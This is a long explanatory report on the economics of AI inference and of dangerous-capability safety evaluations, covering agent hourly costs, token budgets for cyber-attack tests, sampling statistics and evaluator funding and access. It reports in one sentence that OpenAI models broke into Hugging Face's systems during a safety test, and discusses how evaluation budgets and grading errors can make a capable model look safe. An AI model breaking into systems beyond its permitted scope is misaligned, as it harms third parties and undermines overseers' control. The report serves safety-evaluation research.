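A customer who keeps using the same type of product should expect savings closer to Zhu's rate, while one who tests every new model and switches whenever possible can save much more. In a sample of 56 models on one marketplace in 2025, Zhu's index fell about 7-fold a year when every model counted equally and 21-fold when the most heavily used models counted most. The sample is too small to correct the main index, but it suggests that many customers moved to better-value models.

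### What an agent costs per hour

None of these rates shows whether the newest models are becoming more expensive relative to the people whose work they might do. Ord tried to answer that question by calculating hourly rates for agents. He used a METR chart that plots an agent's budget against its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. He could not use METR's total spending because METR lets agents keep working until more computation no longer helps, and sometimes far beyond that point.

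At first, a 1% larger budget extends the horizon by more than 1%, so the hourly cost (the budget divided by the horizon) falls. The hourly cost is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where a 1% larger budget extends the horizon by exactly 1%. Beyond that point, the hourly cost rises. He defines the saturation point as the point where extending the horizon by 1% takes a 10% larger budget. He says the 10% figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves flatten out.

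GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. The longer task cost about 24 times as much, though it was less than three times as long. A human engineer at $120 an hour would also charge $240 for the longer task, but GPT-5 would fail half the time. If failed attempts cost the same and someone can recognise them, each success would cost $480 on average.

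Ord compared several agents and found that those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. If this continues, a new model may be able to do a task long before anyone can afford to use it for that task.

The price data are the weakest part of this argument. METR apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from o1's costs, which could make the estimates several times too high. A later METR chart that used token counts instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. Some agents also did not submit answers until the budget was almost gone, which distorted the ends of their curves. Ord called his evidence "moderate" in the essay, but in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* he described it as only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

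Even with better prices, dividing the spending limit by the measured horizon would tend to overstate what a typical task costs. The chart shows the most an agent may spend on any task, and a task counts as failed if the agent exceeds that limit. With a limit of $240, an agent may finish many two-hour tasks for much less and need the full amount only for the longest tasks it completes, which also help to raise its measured horizon.

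### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI objects that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available at its release. The comparison therefore shows what new capabilities cost at first, but not how quickly they become cheaper. Epoch AI attributes falling costs to smaller models trained on the output of larger ones and models that reason more concisely, as well as better chips and the serving techniques described earlier. The FrontierMath result, a threefold fall in cost over eight months, is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year.

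The waiting time before a task becomes affordable follows from two numbers. If an agent first does a task at R times the human price and the cost then falls by a factor of f each year, it matches the human price after

ln(R) / ln(f)

years. At ten times the human price, the wait is one year if costs fall tenfold a year and 1.4 years if they fall fivefold. At a hundred times the human price, the wait doubles. Epoch AI is therefore right that a high initial cost need not last, but Ord's concern remains if R rises with each new generation of models.

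Epoch AI also gives reasons why the decline might slow. A model probably needs some minimum number of parameters to work well as a general agent, however good the model it was distilled from. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work, and they tend to do disproportionately well on standard tests. Part of the measured price fall may therefore come from comparing a robust large model with a small one that matches it only on the test. A customer who switched to the small model could lose some of the savings to errors and repeated attempts.

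### Whether reinforcement learning scales poorly

The two sides also disagree about how costs will change as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much inference raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many percentage points. Each further gain of that size requires multiplying the compute by 100 again, so matching the improvement from inference would take about 10,000 times (100 × 100) as much reinforcement learning.

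Ord found broadly similar results for o3 and GPT-5. If he is right, developers will soon reach the limits of reinforcement learning and will have to rely on longer reasoning, which customers pay for each time they use a model. In the discussion thread, he expects that inference costs will limit that approach too and that developers will partly return to pretraining.

Epoch AI considers the 10,000 figure unreliable. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and the slopes were estimated from few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as much as another for the same increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1. When OpenAI trained o1, reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total cost, so the company had little reason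 to make it efficient.

However, they agree that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI also accepts that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, paying for that inference is often cheaper than further training.

### What data would settle the disagreement

Roodman and Emberson's results support Epoch AI on the price of old capabilities, and the 13-fold annual decline they found is faster than the 5- to 10-fold decline Epoch AI assumed in its reply. But their tests use exam questions, maths problems and puzzles, and a small model that does well on those may still fail at a long agent task. Zhu's data cannot supply the missing evidence on such tasks, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest for a given score in Roodman and Emberson's data between April 2025 and July 2026.

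Testing whether Epoch AI's claim holds for agents would require running the same long tasks every few months and recording the lowest cost at which any agent completes them. The tasks would have to stay private so that developers could not train on them. If the cost of completing a two-hour task fell as fast as the cost of answering an exam question, distillation would be less of a concern.

Testing Ord's claim requires comparing what each new model costs to run on the hardest tasks it can do, including failed attempts, with what a human would charge for the same tasks. If the ratio of model cost to human cost rose from one model to the next, that would support his claim, even if every task became cheaper within a year. For reinforcement learning, developers would have to publish scores alongside the actual amounts of training and inference compute, which OpenAI left out of its o1 charts.

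## Setting the compute budget for a safety evaluation

A tester who wants to know whether a new model can break into a computer network has to decide in advance how much computation to allow it. The usual limit is a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use on one attempt at a task. Some testers limit the number of steps, the time or the money instead. Without a limit, a model that gets stuck could keep running up costs for days. But an attempt that reaches the limit counts as a failure even if the model was close to a solution, so a low budget can make a dangerous model look harmless.

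### Why long tasks suffer first

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* plots this for 78 cybersecurity tasks of its own and 211 software tasks from METR, using the fewest tokens with which any tested agent solved each one. The trend is roughly

tokens ∝ (human time)^k

with k between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person a minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour costs millions. If an agent needs 5 million tokens for a one-hour task, it should need between 21 million and 40 million for an eight-hour task. With a budget of 10 million, it would fail the longer task however capable it was. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, so the formula gives only a first guess at a budget.

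A fixed token budget stops models before they finish the longest tasks, which lowers their estimated time horizon. AISI estimates that the best recent models can complete cybersecurity tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert around 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

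### The study by AISI and Irregular

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how AISI and the security company Irregular tested the effect of larger budgets. Each organisation ran leading models released up to November 2025 on some of its private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the agent acts and sees the result. No model can take in 50 million tokens at once, so AISI's scaffold compacted the earlier parts of each attempt to make room for new ones.

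The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, while older models gained less. In AISI's tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

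Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do these tasks.

Single attempts were cheap, but the expense comes from running many tasks many times. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per attempt for easy tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. The averages are low for so many tokens, probably because most were stored input, which is much cheaper.

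The study is good evidence that tests with small compute budgets understate models' cyber skills, but it covers only cybersecurity, where an agent can usually check whether an attack has worked. AISI and Irregular could not measure how much of the gain came from their scaffolds rather than the models. They also made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data.

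### Whether other tests level off

Researchers at AISI later repeated the experiment in other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five tests, and added AISI's cyber results for comparison. The models could submit any number of answers, and in half of the attempts they received feedback after each answer on whether it was right.

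| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain from the increase | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One or two of six |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
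| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

These gains are averages, and individual models differed widely. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks. Still, the cyber tests, which matter most for safety, are among those that most clearly needed more than the largest budget.

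To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

Here B is the largest budget, and g is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. Scores on TerminalBench rose 1.3 points when the budget increased by only about a third, equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase.

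The rule is strict, because g stays below 1 only if the last doubling adds less than 0.3 percentage points. Each model attempted AISI's 71 short cyber tasks five times, for a total of 355 attempts. One extra success in the last doubling would leave g just under 1, and two would raise it above 1. A tester should therefore look at the whole curve and not rely on the last few successes.

A flat curve can also have different causes. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, the oldest probably because it lacked the skills and the newest because it had already completed most of the steps. In other tests, agents may reach a limit on turns or time before they run out of tokens, which makes the curve look flat too soon.

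The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25 points when the models learned whether they were right and by 9 points when they did not. A tester has to choose whichever setup is closer to real misuse. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon may not learn for weeks whether its advice was correct.

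A tester also cannot simply replace one long attempt with several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget this way worked best on tests where the model only answers questions, and worst on tests where it works with files and programs over many steps. In a hacking test, ten attempts of 5 million tokens are therefore a poor substitute for one attempt of 50 million.

### Budgets that go out of date

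On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while most newer models' scores were still rising at the largest budget. Across most tests, newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but did not always use fewer tokens. AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra compute. It estimates that the cyber time horizon grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

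Ruiloba Portilla found in public test results that the largest budget from which models still benefit has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. This differs slightly from the previous finding, which came from different tests, but both imply that a budget large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

### How to choose a budget

A tester can draw the whole curve of success rate against token budget from one set of long attempts. The tester runs every attempt with the largest budget they can afford and records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. An attempt that first succeeded after 8 million tokens counts as a success at budgets of 8 million or more and as a failure at smaller ones. The success rate at each budget is the share of attempts that count as successes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security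 agents, recommends this method because it compares budgets using the same attempts.

The method cannot show how an agent would perform beyond the original limit. In that paper, DeepSeek-V4-Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but its original limit was so low that there was little to compare. METR also warns that agents may work differently if they know their budget, as a person would plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. An agent with 50 million tokens may explore at length before trying anything, so cutting its attempt off at 5 million could understate how well it would do with a real limit of 5 million.

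If the curve has levelled off, the budget was probably large enough, and the tester can report the final score. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower limit, and the tester has to raise the budget or report how steep the curve is.

METR follows this approach in its own tests. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR raised the budget partly because its interface made the agent use more tokens per action. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a standard evaluation consists of six attempts per task, or about 1,000 in total, after which staff check whether the token budget was sufficient. The attempts should take about a day, but software failures and checks for cheating usually extend the work to one or two weeks.

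Spending more does not always improve a model's score. On BOTS v1, a test in which agents investigate a security incident, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some of its competitors. On general tests, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) found that setting a model to reason harder lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons. A higher reasoning setting changes how an agent works, whereas a longer budget only allows it to continue. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should try more than one setting.

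Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, argued in a 2026 ICML conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He proposes that developers publish plots of performance against compute and revise their risk frameworks to allow for users who spend heavily. A limit of, say, 20% success on a hacking test means little unless the framework also states the budget. In AISI's example, the same model would be well below that limit with 2 million tokens and above it with 50 million.

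### The cost of each success

A curve of success against tokens shows what a model can do, but not whether anyone would pay for it. Irregular therefore uses cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester runs 100 attempts at one task with different spending limits. Failed attempts use the whole limit, while successful ones stop early.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
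|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $99 | $49.50 |
| $4 | 20 | $370 | $18.50 |
| $10 | 25 | $835 | $33.40 |

The cost per success is lowest at an intermediate spending limit, here about $4. Under a very low limit, almost every attempt fails and the money is wasted, while a very high limit means paying for agents that have already made a mistake they can't recover from. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult tasks.

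AISI suggests looking for this minimum to avoid overspending. It is the right figure for estimating how cheaply someone could use a model for an attack. It is less suitable for measuring the most a model can do, because a tester who stopped at $4 in the example would miss a fifth of the successes. Those last five successes cost $93 each, which is expensive for a tester but trivial for a criminal attacking a bank.

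### How many attempts are enough

At AISI's average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost

100 × 10 × $10 = $10,000

for one model with one scaffold. Whether ten attempts are enough depends on what the tester wants to know. If a model succeeds with probability p, the standard error of the measured rate, or its typical distance from the true one, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of attempts. With a success rate of 30% and ten attempts, the standard error is 14 points, so a model that succeeds three times out of ten might have a true rate of anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Bringing the error down to 5 points takes 84 attempts, which would cost $840 for one task and $84,000 for all 100.

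The average over all tasks is much more precise than the estimate for any single task. If the model succeeds 30% of the time on every task, the 1,000 attempts in the $10,000 evaluation give the average to within about 1.4 points. A tester who needs only the overall score can therefore run few attempts on most tasks and spend more on the few that would be most dangerous in practice.

Repeating each task helps less if a model always solves some tasks and never solves others. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the 100 tasks are a sample from all possible hacking tasks, and the model either always or never solves each one. If it solves 30, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points no matter how often the tester repeats the tasks, and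 halving it would take 400 tasks.

A result with no successes is the most reassuring but also the hardest to interpret. After ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1% or higher takes 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $3,000 for a single task. Low rates matter because an attacker can try again. With a 5% success rate per attempt, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, which would cost $200.

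Longer tasks will raise all these figures. AISI expects tasks that take a person a week to require billions of tokens. If $10 buys at most 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost at least $200, and 1,000 attempts of that length would cost at least $200,000.

### The cost of making the test

The $10,000 pays only for running an existing test. METR also hires people to attempt its tasks, to measure how long each one takes. In an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein estimated from memory that METR had spent between tens of thousands and perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars on this for its main set of tasks. He said that creating the tasks cost even more.

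Both costs grow with task length. Three engineers at $120 an hour would charge $14,400 to attempt one 40-hour task, which is more than the computation for the whole example evaluation. Unlike the computation, this work does not need to be repeated for every new model, as long as the tasks stay private and hard enough.

### What published evaluations cost

The table shows prices that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collected in April 2026, with the example above for comparison.

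| Evaluation | What the price covers | Price | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at AISI's average cost | One model, 100 tasks, ten attempts each | $10,000 | A dangerous capability (hacking) |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests | About $40,000, or $320,000 with eight repeats | General ability |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 AI papers | About $9,500 | AI research |
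| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | AI engineering |
| RE-Bench | One pass through seven research tasks | $140 to $840 for chips | AI research |

Only the first directly tests a dangerous capability. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and Kapoor and colleagues explicitly leave out cybersecurity. They give the same total of about $40,000, for 21,730 attempts.

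The three tests of AI research and engineering fall in between. They measure useful skills, but METR uses RE-Bench to look for early signs of automated AI research, which it considers a possible route to a loss of human control. None of the evaluations in the table tests whether a model deceives its users or behaves differently when it detects a test.

The prices are not directly comparable. The RE-Bench price covers the chips that agents use for up to eight hours per task, but not the agents' tokens or the 71 attempts by human experts that provide the baseline. The PaperBench price consists mostly of $8,000 to run an agent with OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since replaced, and $1,320 to have another model grade the results.

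Some of the leaderboard's cost figures are also wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculated the costs from the original logs and found that 70 of 134 runs showed exactly twice the true amount. When one logging program recorded a call made through another, the software added up both records. The project's maintainers confirmed the error. If they calculated the $40,000 the same way, the real bill was lower.

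The same audit found an error that matters more for safety. On a customer-service test, the grading software checked an agent's work only if the conversation ended in a particular way. One general-purpose agent often ended it differently, so the software graded only 51% of its attempts and recorded the others as failures. Grading all of them raised the agent's accuracy on the affected tasks from 30% to 43%. In a test of a dangerous capability, the same kind of error would make a model look safer than it is, and a larger token budget would not correct it. Liu recommends that testers report the share of attempts they graded, which adds almost nothing to the cost of a test.

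### Choosing the most informative questions

Testers can save the most on static tests, in which a model answers separate questions. Many of the questions add little information, because almost every model gets them right or almost every model gets them wrong. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, identifies the useful ones. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

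P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information a question provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. For equal values of a, a question with a 50% chance of success provides about five times as much information as one with a 5% chance.

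A project called tinyBenchmarks used this theory to cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites work by Perlitz and colleagues on HELM, a large collection of language tests. They produced nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computation. They also proposed testing all models using little computation first, then testing only the best ones thoroughly.

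The savings are much smaller for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. On eight tests, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making evaluation roughly two to three times cheaper, but each remaining task still requires a long and expensive attempt.

The filter preserved the ranking of the agents, but predictions of their actual scores became unreliable when the scaffold changed or newer agents appeared. This is acceptable for a leaderboard but a serious weakness in a safety test, which has to establish whether a model has crossed a fixed limit. The filter also removes every task that no earlier model could solve, so testers would miss a model's first success on one of those tasks, which they need to notice. The filter is therefore better suited to routine comparisons run between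 major evaluations.

### Tests that train models

Testers can save little compute when a test involves training. Evaluating one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, or 960 chip-hours on H100s. Each result depends on a complete training run, so a tester cannot reduce the compute by sampling a few questions, as they could with an exam.

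Testers can make an evaluation cheaper by measuring less. A version of PaperBench called Code-Dev grades the agent's code without running it, which reduces the cost from about $9,500 to $4,200. But Code-Dev cannot detect when plausible code fails to reproduce the paper's results.

### Sharing results and predicting long runs

Several organisations often pay to run the same model on the same test. If they shared complete logs instead of only the final scores, others could reuse them to study reliability or the effect of smaller budgets. The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes better evaluation practices, has created Every Eval Ever, a common format for sharing this data.

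Sharing saves money only if the logs are accurate. Liu found that 68% of 2,334 public records from the customer-service test listed actions by the grading software as the agent's own. In 58 of them, the agent had done nothing, but the record showed a complete, correct solution. In safety testing, logs of successful attacks could also help attackers, and published tasks may end up in the training data of later models. Testers can share such logs with trusted partners, but probably not with everyone.

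A tester could also run short attempts and predict the results of longer ones. If success rises from 20% at 5 million tokens to 24% at 10 million, the logarithmic rule predicts about 33% at 50 million, for a fifth of the maximum cost of the longer attempts. The prediction could easily be wrong, since a one-point change in the measured increase would move it by more than two points.

Results are hardest to predict for the most difficult tasks. On The Last Ones, no attempt with fewer than 30 million tokens completed the attack, so there is no success rate to extrapolate from. AISI also records how many of the attack's 32 steps an agent completes, which at least shows whether it is making progress. AISI is working on ways to forecast large-budget results from smaller runs but still lists this as an open question. Until someone has tested such forecasts on new models, using them to decide where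 to spend more is safer than using them to replace long attempts.

### Why testers cannot wait for lower prices

Waiting would be the simplest way to save money, because the price of a fixed capability falls quickly. At the 13-fold annual decline that Roodman and Emberson estimated, the $10,000 evaluation would cost about $770 a year later. Even if the price of agent tasks fell only fivefold, it would cost $2,000.

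In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a short talk given within a year of the first reasoning models, Ben Cottier explains why the delay is a problem. He estimates that testing new capabilities thoroughly and on time could cost millions of dollars a year. But soon after a capability first appears, it becomes cheap enough for many more people to use. Without the expensive tests, it is hard to foresee the effects of that wider use, which may be only months away.

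Cottier's argument applies directly to misuse, though he does not discuss it specifically, because the price falls for attackers and testers at the same time. In the example with a $10 limit, a successful attack costs $33.40 today and would cost $2.57 after a 13-fold decline. The attack becomes affordable when the test does, and by then anyone with access to the model has had a year to try it.

Falling prices are also a reason to test with larger budgets than most attackers would pay today. If costs fall 13-fold in a year, an attempt that costs $100 in a test today will cost anyone about $8 a year later.

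## Finding out who can run safety evaluations

A safety test with 1,000 attempts at hacking tasks can cost about $10,000, and more attempts or longer tasks can raise that to $100,000 or $1 million. Besides money for the computation, the tester needs skilled staff and, if the model is not on sale yet, the developer's permission to use it.

### Who tests models

Developers have the most money and the best access. They can test every unreleased version of a model on their own chips and examine its training data. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing came to almost $10 billion, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. But a developer that finds a serious danger may have to delay a product, which gives it a reason not to look too hard.

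Governments have set up their own bodies, including AISI in the UK, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the EU's AI Office. AISI can evidently pay for large evaluations, since it has allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its tests. Governments also pay for outside help. METR lists AISI among its funders and has a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

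METR is one of the best-known non-profit evaluators. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, puts its workforce at around 35 and the highest salary in its job advertisements at $503,000. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. The organization relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and it refuses donations even from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

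Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research studies whether models work covertly against their developers, Transluce investigates behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and SecureBio covers biological risks. Commercial evaluators such as Irregular and EquiStamp can charge for their work, and their clients may include the developers of the models they test. University researchers generally use models through the same paid interfaces as other customers, or download open-weight models, so they usually have to wait until a model is released before they can test it.

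### What different budgets would pay for

The $10,000 evaluation would cost $100,000 with ten times as many attempts. A tester with $1 million could run 5,000 attempts at tasks that take a person a week, if each attempt used a billion tokens and cost $200.

Two published figures give a better idea of an evaluator's yearly needs than the $71 million, which donors may pay out over several years. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of the organisation's three main areas of work in 2026. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $600,000 grant for compute in July 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI mostly runs general benchmarks, but it pays for the same kind of computation as a safety tester.

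The table shows how many evaluations each sum would buy if the organisation spent it on nothing else.

| Sum | At $10,000 each | At $100,000 each | At $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending in one quarter (nearly $10 billion) | Almost 1,000,000 | Almost 100,000 | Almost 10,000 |
| METR's commitments from six months of fundraising ($71 million) | 7,100 | 710 | 71 |
| Funding METR sought for 2026 ($15 million) | 1,500 | 150 | 15 |
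| Epoch AI's compute grant ($600,000) | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Hypothetical university group ($50,000) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

METR could afford many evaluations at $100,000 each. Ten $1 million evaluations a year would use two thirds of the $15 million, which also has to cover salaries. Epoch AI could run a $100,000 evaluation every two months on its compute grant. That grant is small compared with the $22.7 million that the same funder gave Epoch AI for general support in October 2026. This suggests that compute is not the largest cost even for an organisation that tests models regularly, although Epoch AI also does a lot of other research and can spend general support on compute.

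### Whether costs keep testing inside the laboratories

The university group runs out of money before anything else. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that rising prices could concentrate evaluation inside the companies that build the models. If only those companies can afford reliable results on the most expensive tests, outsiders without subsidies can check the companies' claims only partly or not at all.

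The article supports this mainly with prices. One run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents, can cost $2,829, more than some graduate students' annual travel budget. A publishable comparison of six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI created the cheaper Code-Dev version because many groups could not afford the full test. For a developer that has just spent $50 million to $100 million on training, the PaperBench comparison would add no more than 0.3% to the bill.

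The article also cites a 2023 study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who found that industry's models were 29 times as large as universities' in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Evaluation used to be an exception to this divide because it was cheap compared with training, so university groups could still test large models that they could not build.

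This is good evidence that universities cannot afford the most expensive tests. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because the article doesn't compare prices with the budgets of particular evaluators. It lists government institutes among those that run out of money before they reach a technical limit, but it also cites AISI's unusually large experiments. Most of its prices are also for general tests, not tests of dangerous capabilities. The article proposes subsidies as the solution, and these already exist as grants and free tokens.

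### Short testing periods and limited access

Even a well-funded evaluator can run out of time. In July 2026, Axios reported that some testers were getting days to study a model before release, instead of the weeks they used to get. METR's standard evaluation takes one or two weeks, mostly because of software failures and checks for cheating. A tester with a few days may have to skip some of those checks.

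Sharing access with other testers makes the shortage of time worse. Suppose a developer allows 10 million tokens per minute before release, and four testers share this limit equally. The $10,000 evaluation can use up to 50 billion tokens (1,000 attempts of 50 million). A tester would need three and a half days with the whole limit, but two weeks with a quarter of it. In five days, a tester with a quarter could complete only 360 of the 1,000 attempts at full length. Shortening the attempts would let them fit in more, but it would make the model look less capable. More money would not help unless the developer raised the limit.

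Building harder tests can cost more than running them. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. A flaw becomes unsuitable once its details are public, so EquiStamp might have to keep buying new ones. When Canal raised the problem with one frontier developer, the developer suggested letting the model look for new flaws on the open internet, which would put real systems at risk.

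Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from developers giving access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with a company whose product they may need to criticise. He is clearly right about time and access, because the developer decides both. His explanation fits the price of zero-days less well, because other buyers would still bid for them if the law required developers to cooperate.

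Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that outside testing should begin during training. A misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could already cause harm while the company trains it or uses it internally. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, which showed that such harm was possible.

Testing during training would cost more, because the tester has to repeat the evaluation on several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. Running the $10,000 evaluation on 20 checkpoints would cost $200,000. Perlitz and colleagues noted that evaluating a small research model with many checkpoints could even cost more than pretraining it. The tester would also need access to checkpoints that the developer never intends to release.

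### Finding enough qualified people

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation's problem was a lack of talent, not money. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, she explains that its researchers are hard to find because developers' arguments for the safety of their models are becoming more complex and depend on details of training and safeguard design. Assessing those arguments takes people who follow the research closely and could otherwise work for the developers, so METR has to compete with those companies on pay.

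Staff time can cost more than the computation. At $503,000 a year, a researcher who works 2,000 hours costs about $250 an hour. Spending half an hour on each of 100 records from the $10,000 evaluation, to look for cheating or faulty grading, takes 50 hours and costs almost $12,600. Those 100 records cover only a tenth of the attempts, and longer attempts produce longer records. Other models can read some of the records, but someone has to check that those models don't miss anything important.

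Toby Ord expects the imbalance to grow. He said that the amount of compute that testers can usefully spend on safety evaluations is probably growing faster than an organisation can sustainably add staff. This was an informal guess based on limited data. He also suggested that rising compute costs might affect METR's measurements of ever longer tasks more than other safety tests.

Universities also lose experts to AI companies. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists economists and philosophers who recently left academic jobs for Google DeepMind and Anthropic's research institute. Median salaries for US professors in philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. The chance to study systems that outsiders cannot see may attract them more than the money does.

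Compute is therefore the main limit for some organisations but not others. A university group with $50,000 needs money for compute before anything else. METR could pay for many more evaluations than 25 technical staff could design and check. To test models before release, every outsider needs more time and better access, which only the developer or a government can provide.

### Free tokens and public money

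Free tokens are the simplest way for a developer to help. They cost the developer less than their list price if it normally sells tokens at a profit. Besides METR, the recipients include MATS, a research training programme. MATS's *Financial Transparency* values a March 2026 gift of access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Codex at $120,000. The same value in ordinary tokens would cover twelve of the $10,000 evaluations.

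An evaluator that relies on free tokens from a developer may hesitate to publish criticism for fear of losing the tokens. METR limits this risk by raising its operating budget elsewhere and disclosing the tokens it receives. It could also pay for a $10,000 evaluation itself if a developer withdrew support. A $1 million evaluation would be much harder to fund, so evaluators' dependence on developers is likely to grow as tests become more expensive.

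Publicly funded computing centres would avoid this dependence for some work. A university could use them to test open-weight models or run evaluations that involve training, such as The Well. The centres would not help with closed models, which run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. To test a closed model, a public body would have to buy tokens or persuade the developer to provide them. Public money may therefore do more for safety testing if it is spent on staff and tokens rather than chips.

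### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and said that Anthropic would do so even if others did not. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Evaluators who work inside a company can use its compute, follow a model through training and see evidence that they could not get from any outside test.

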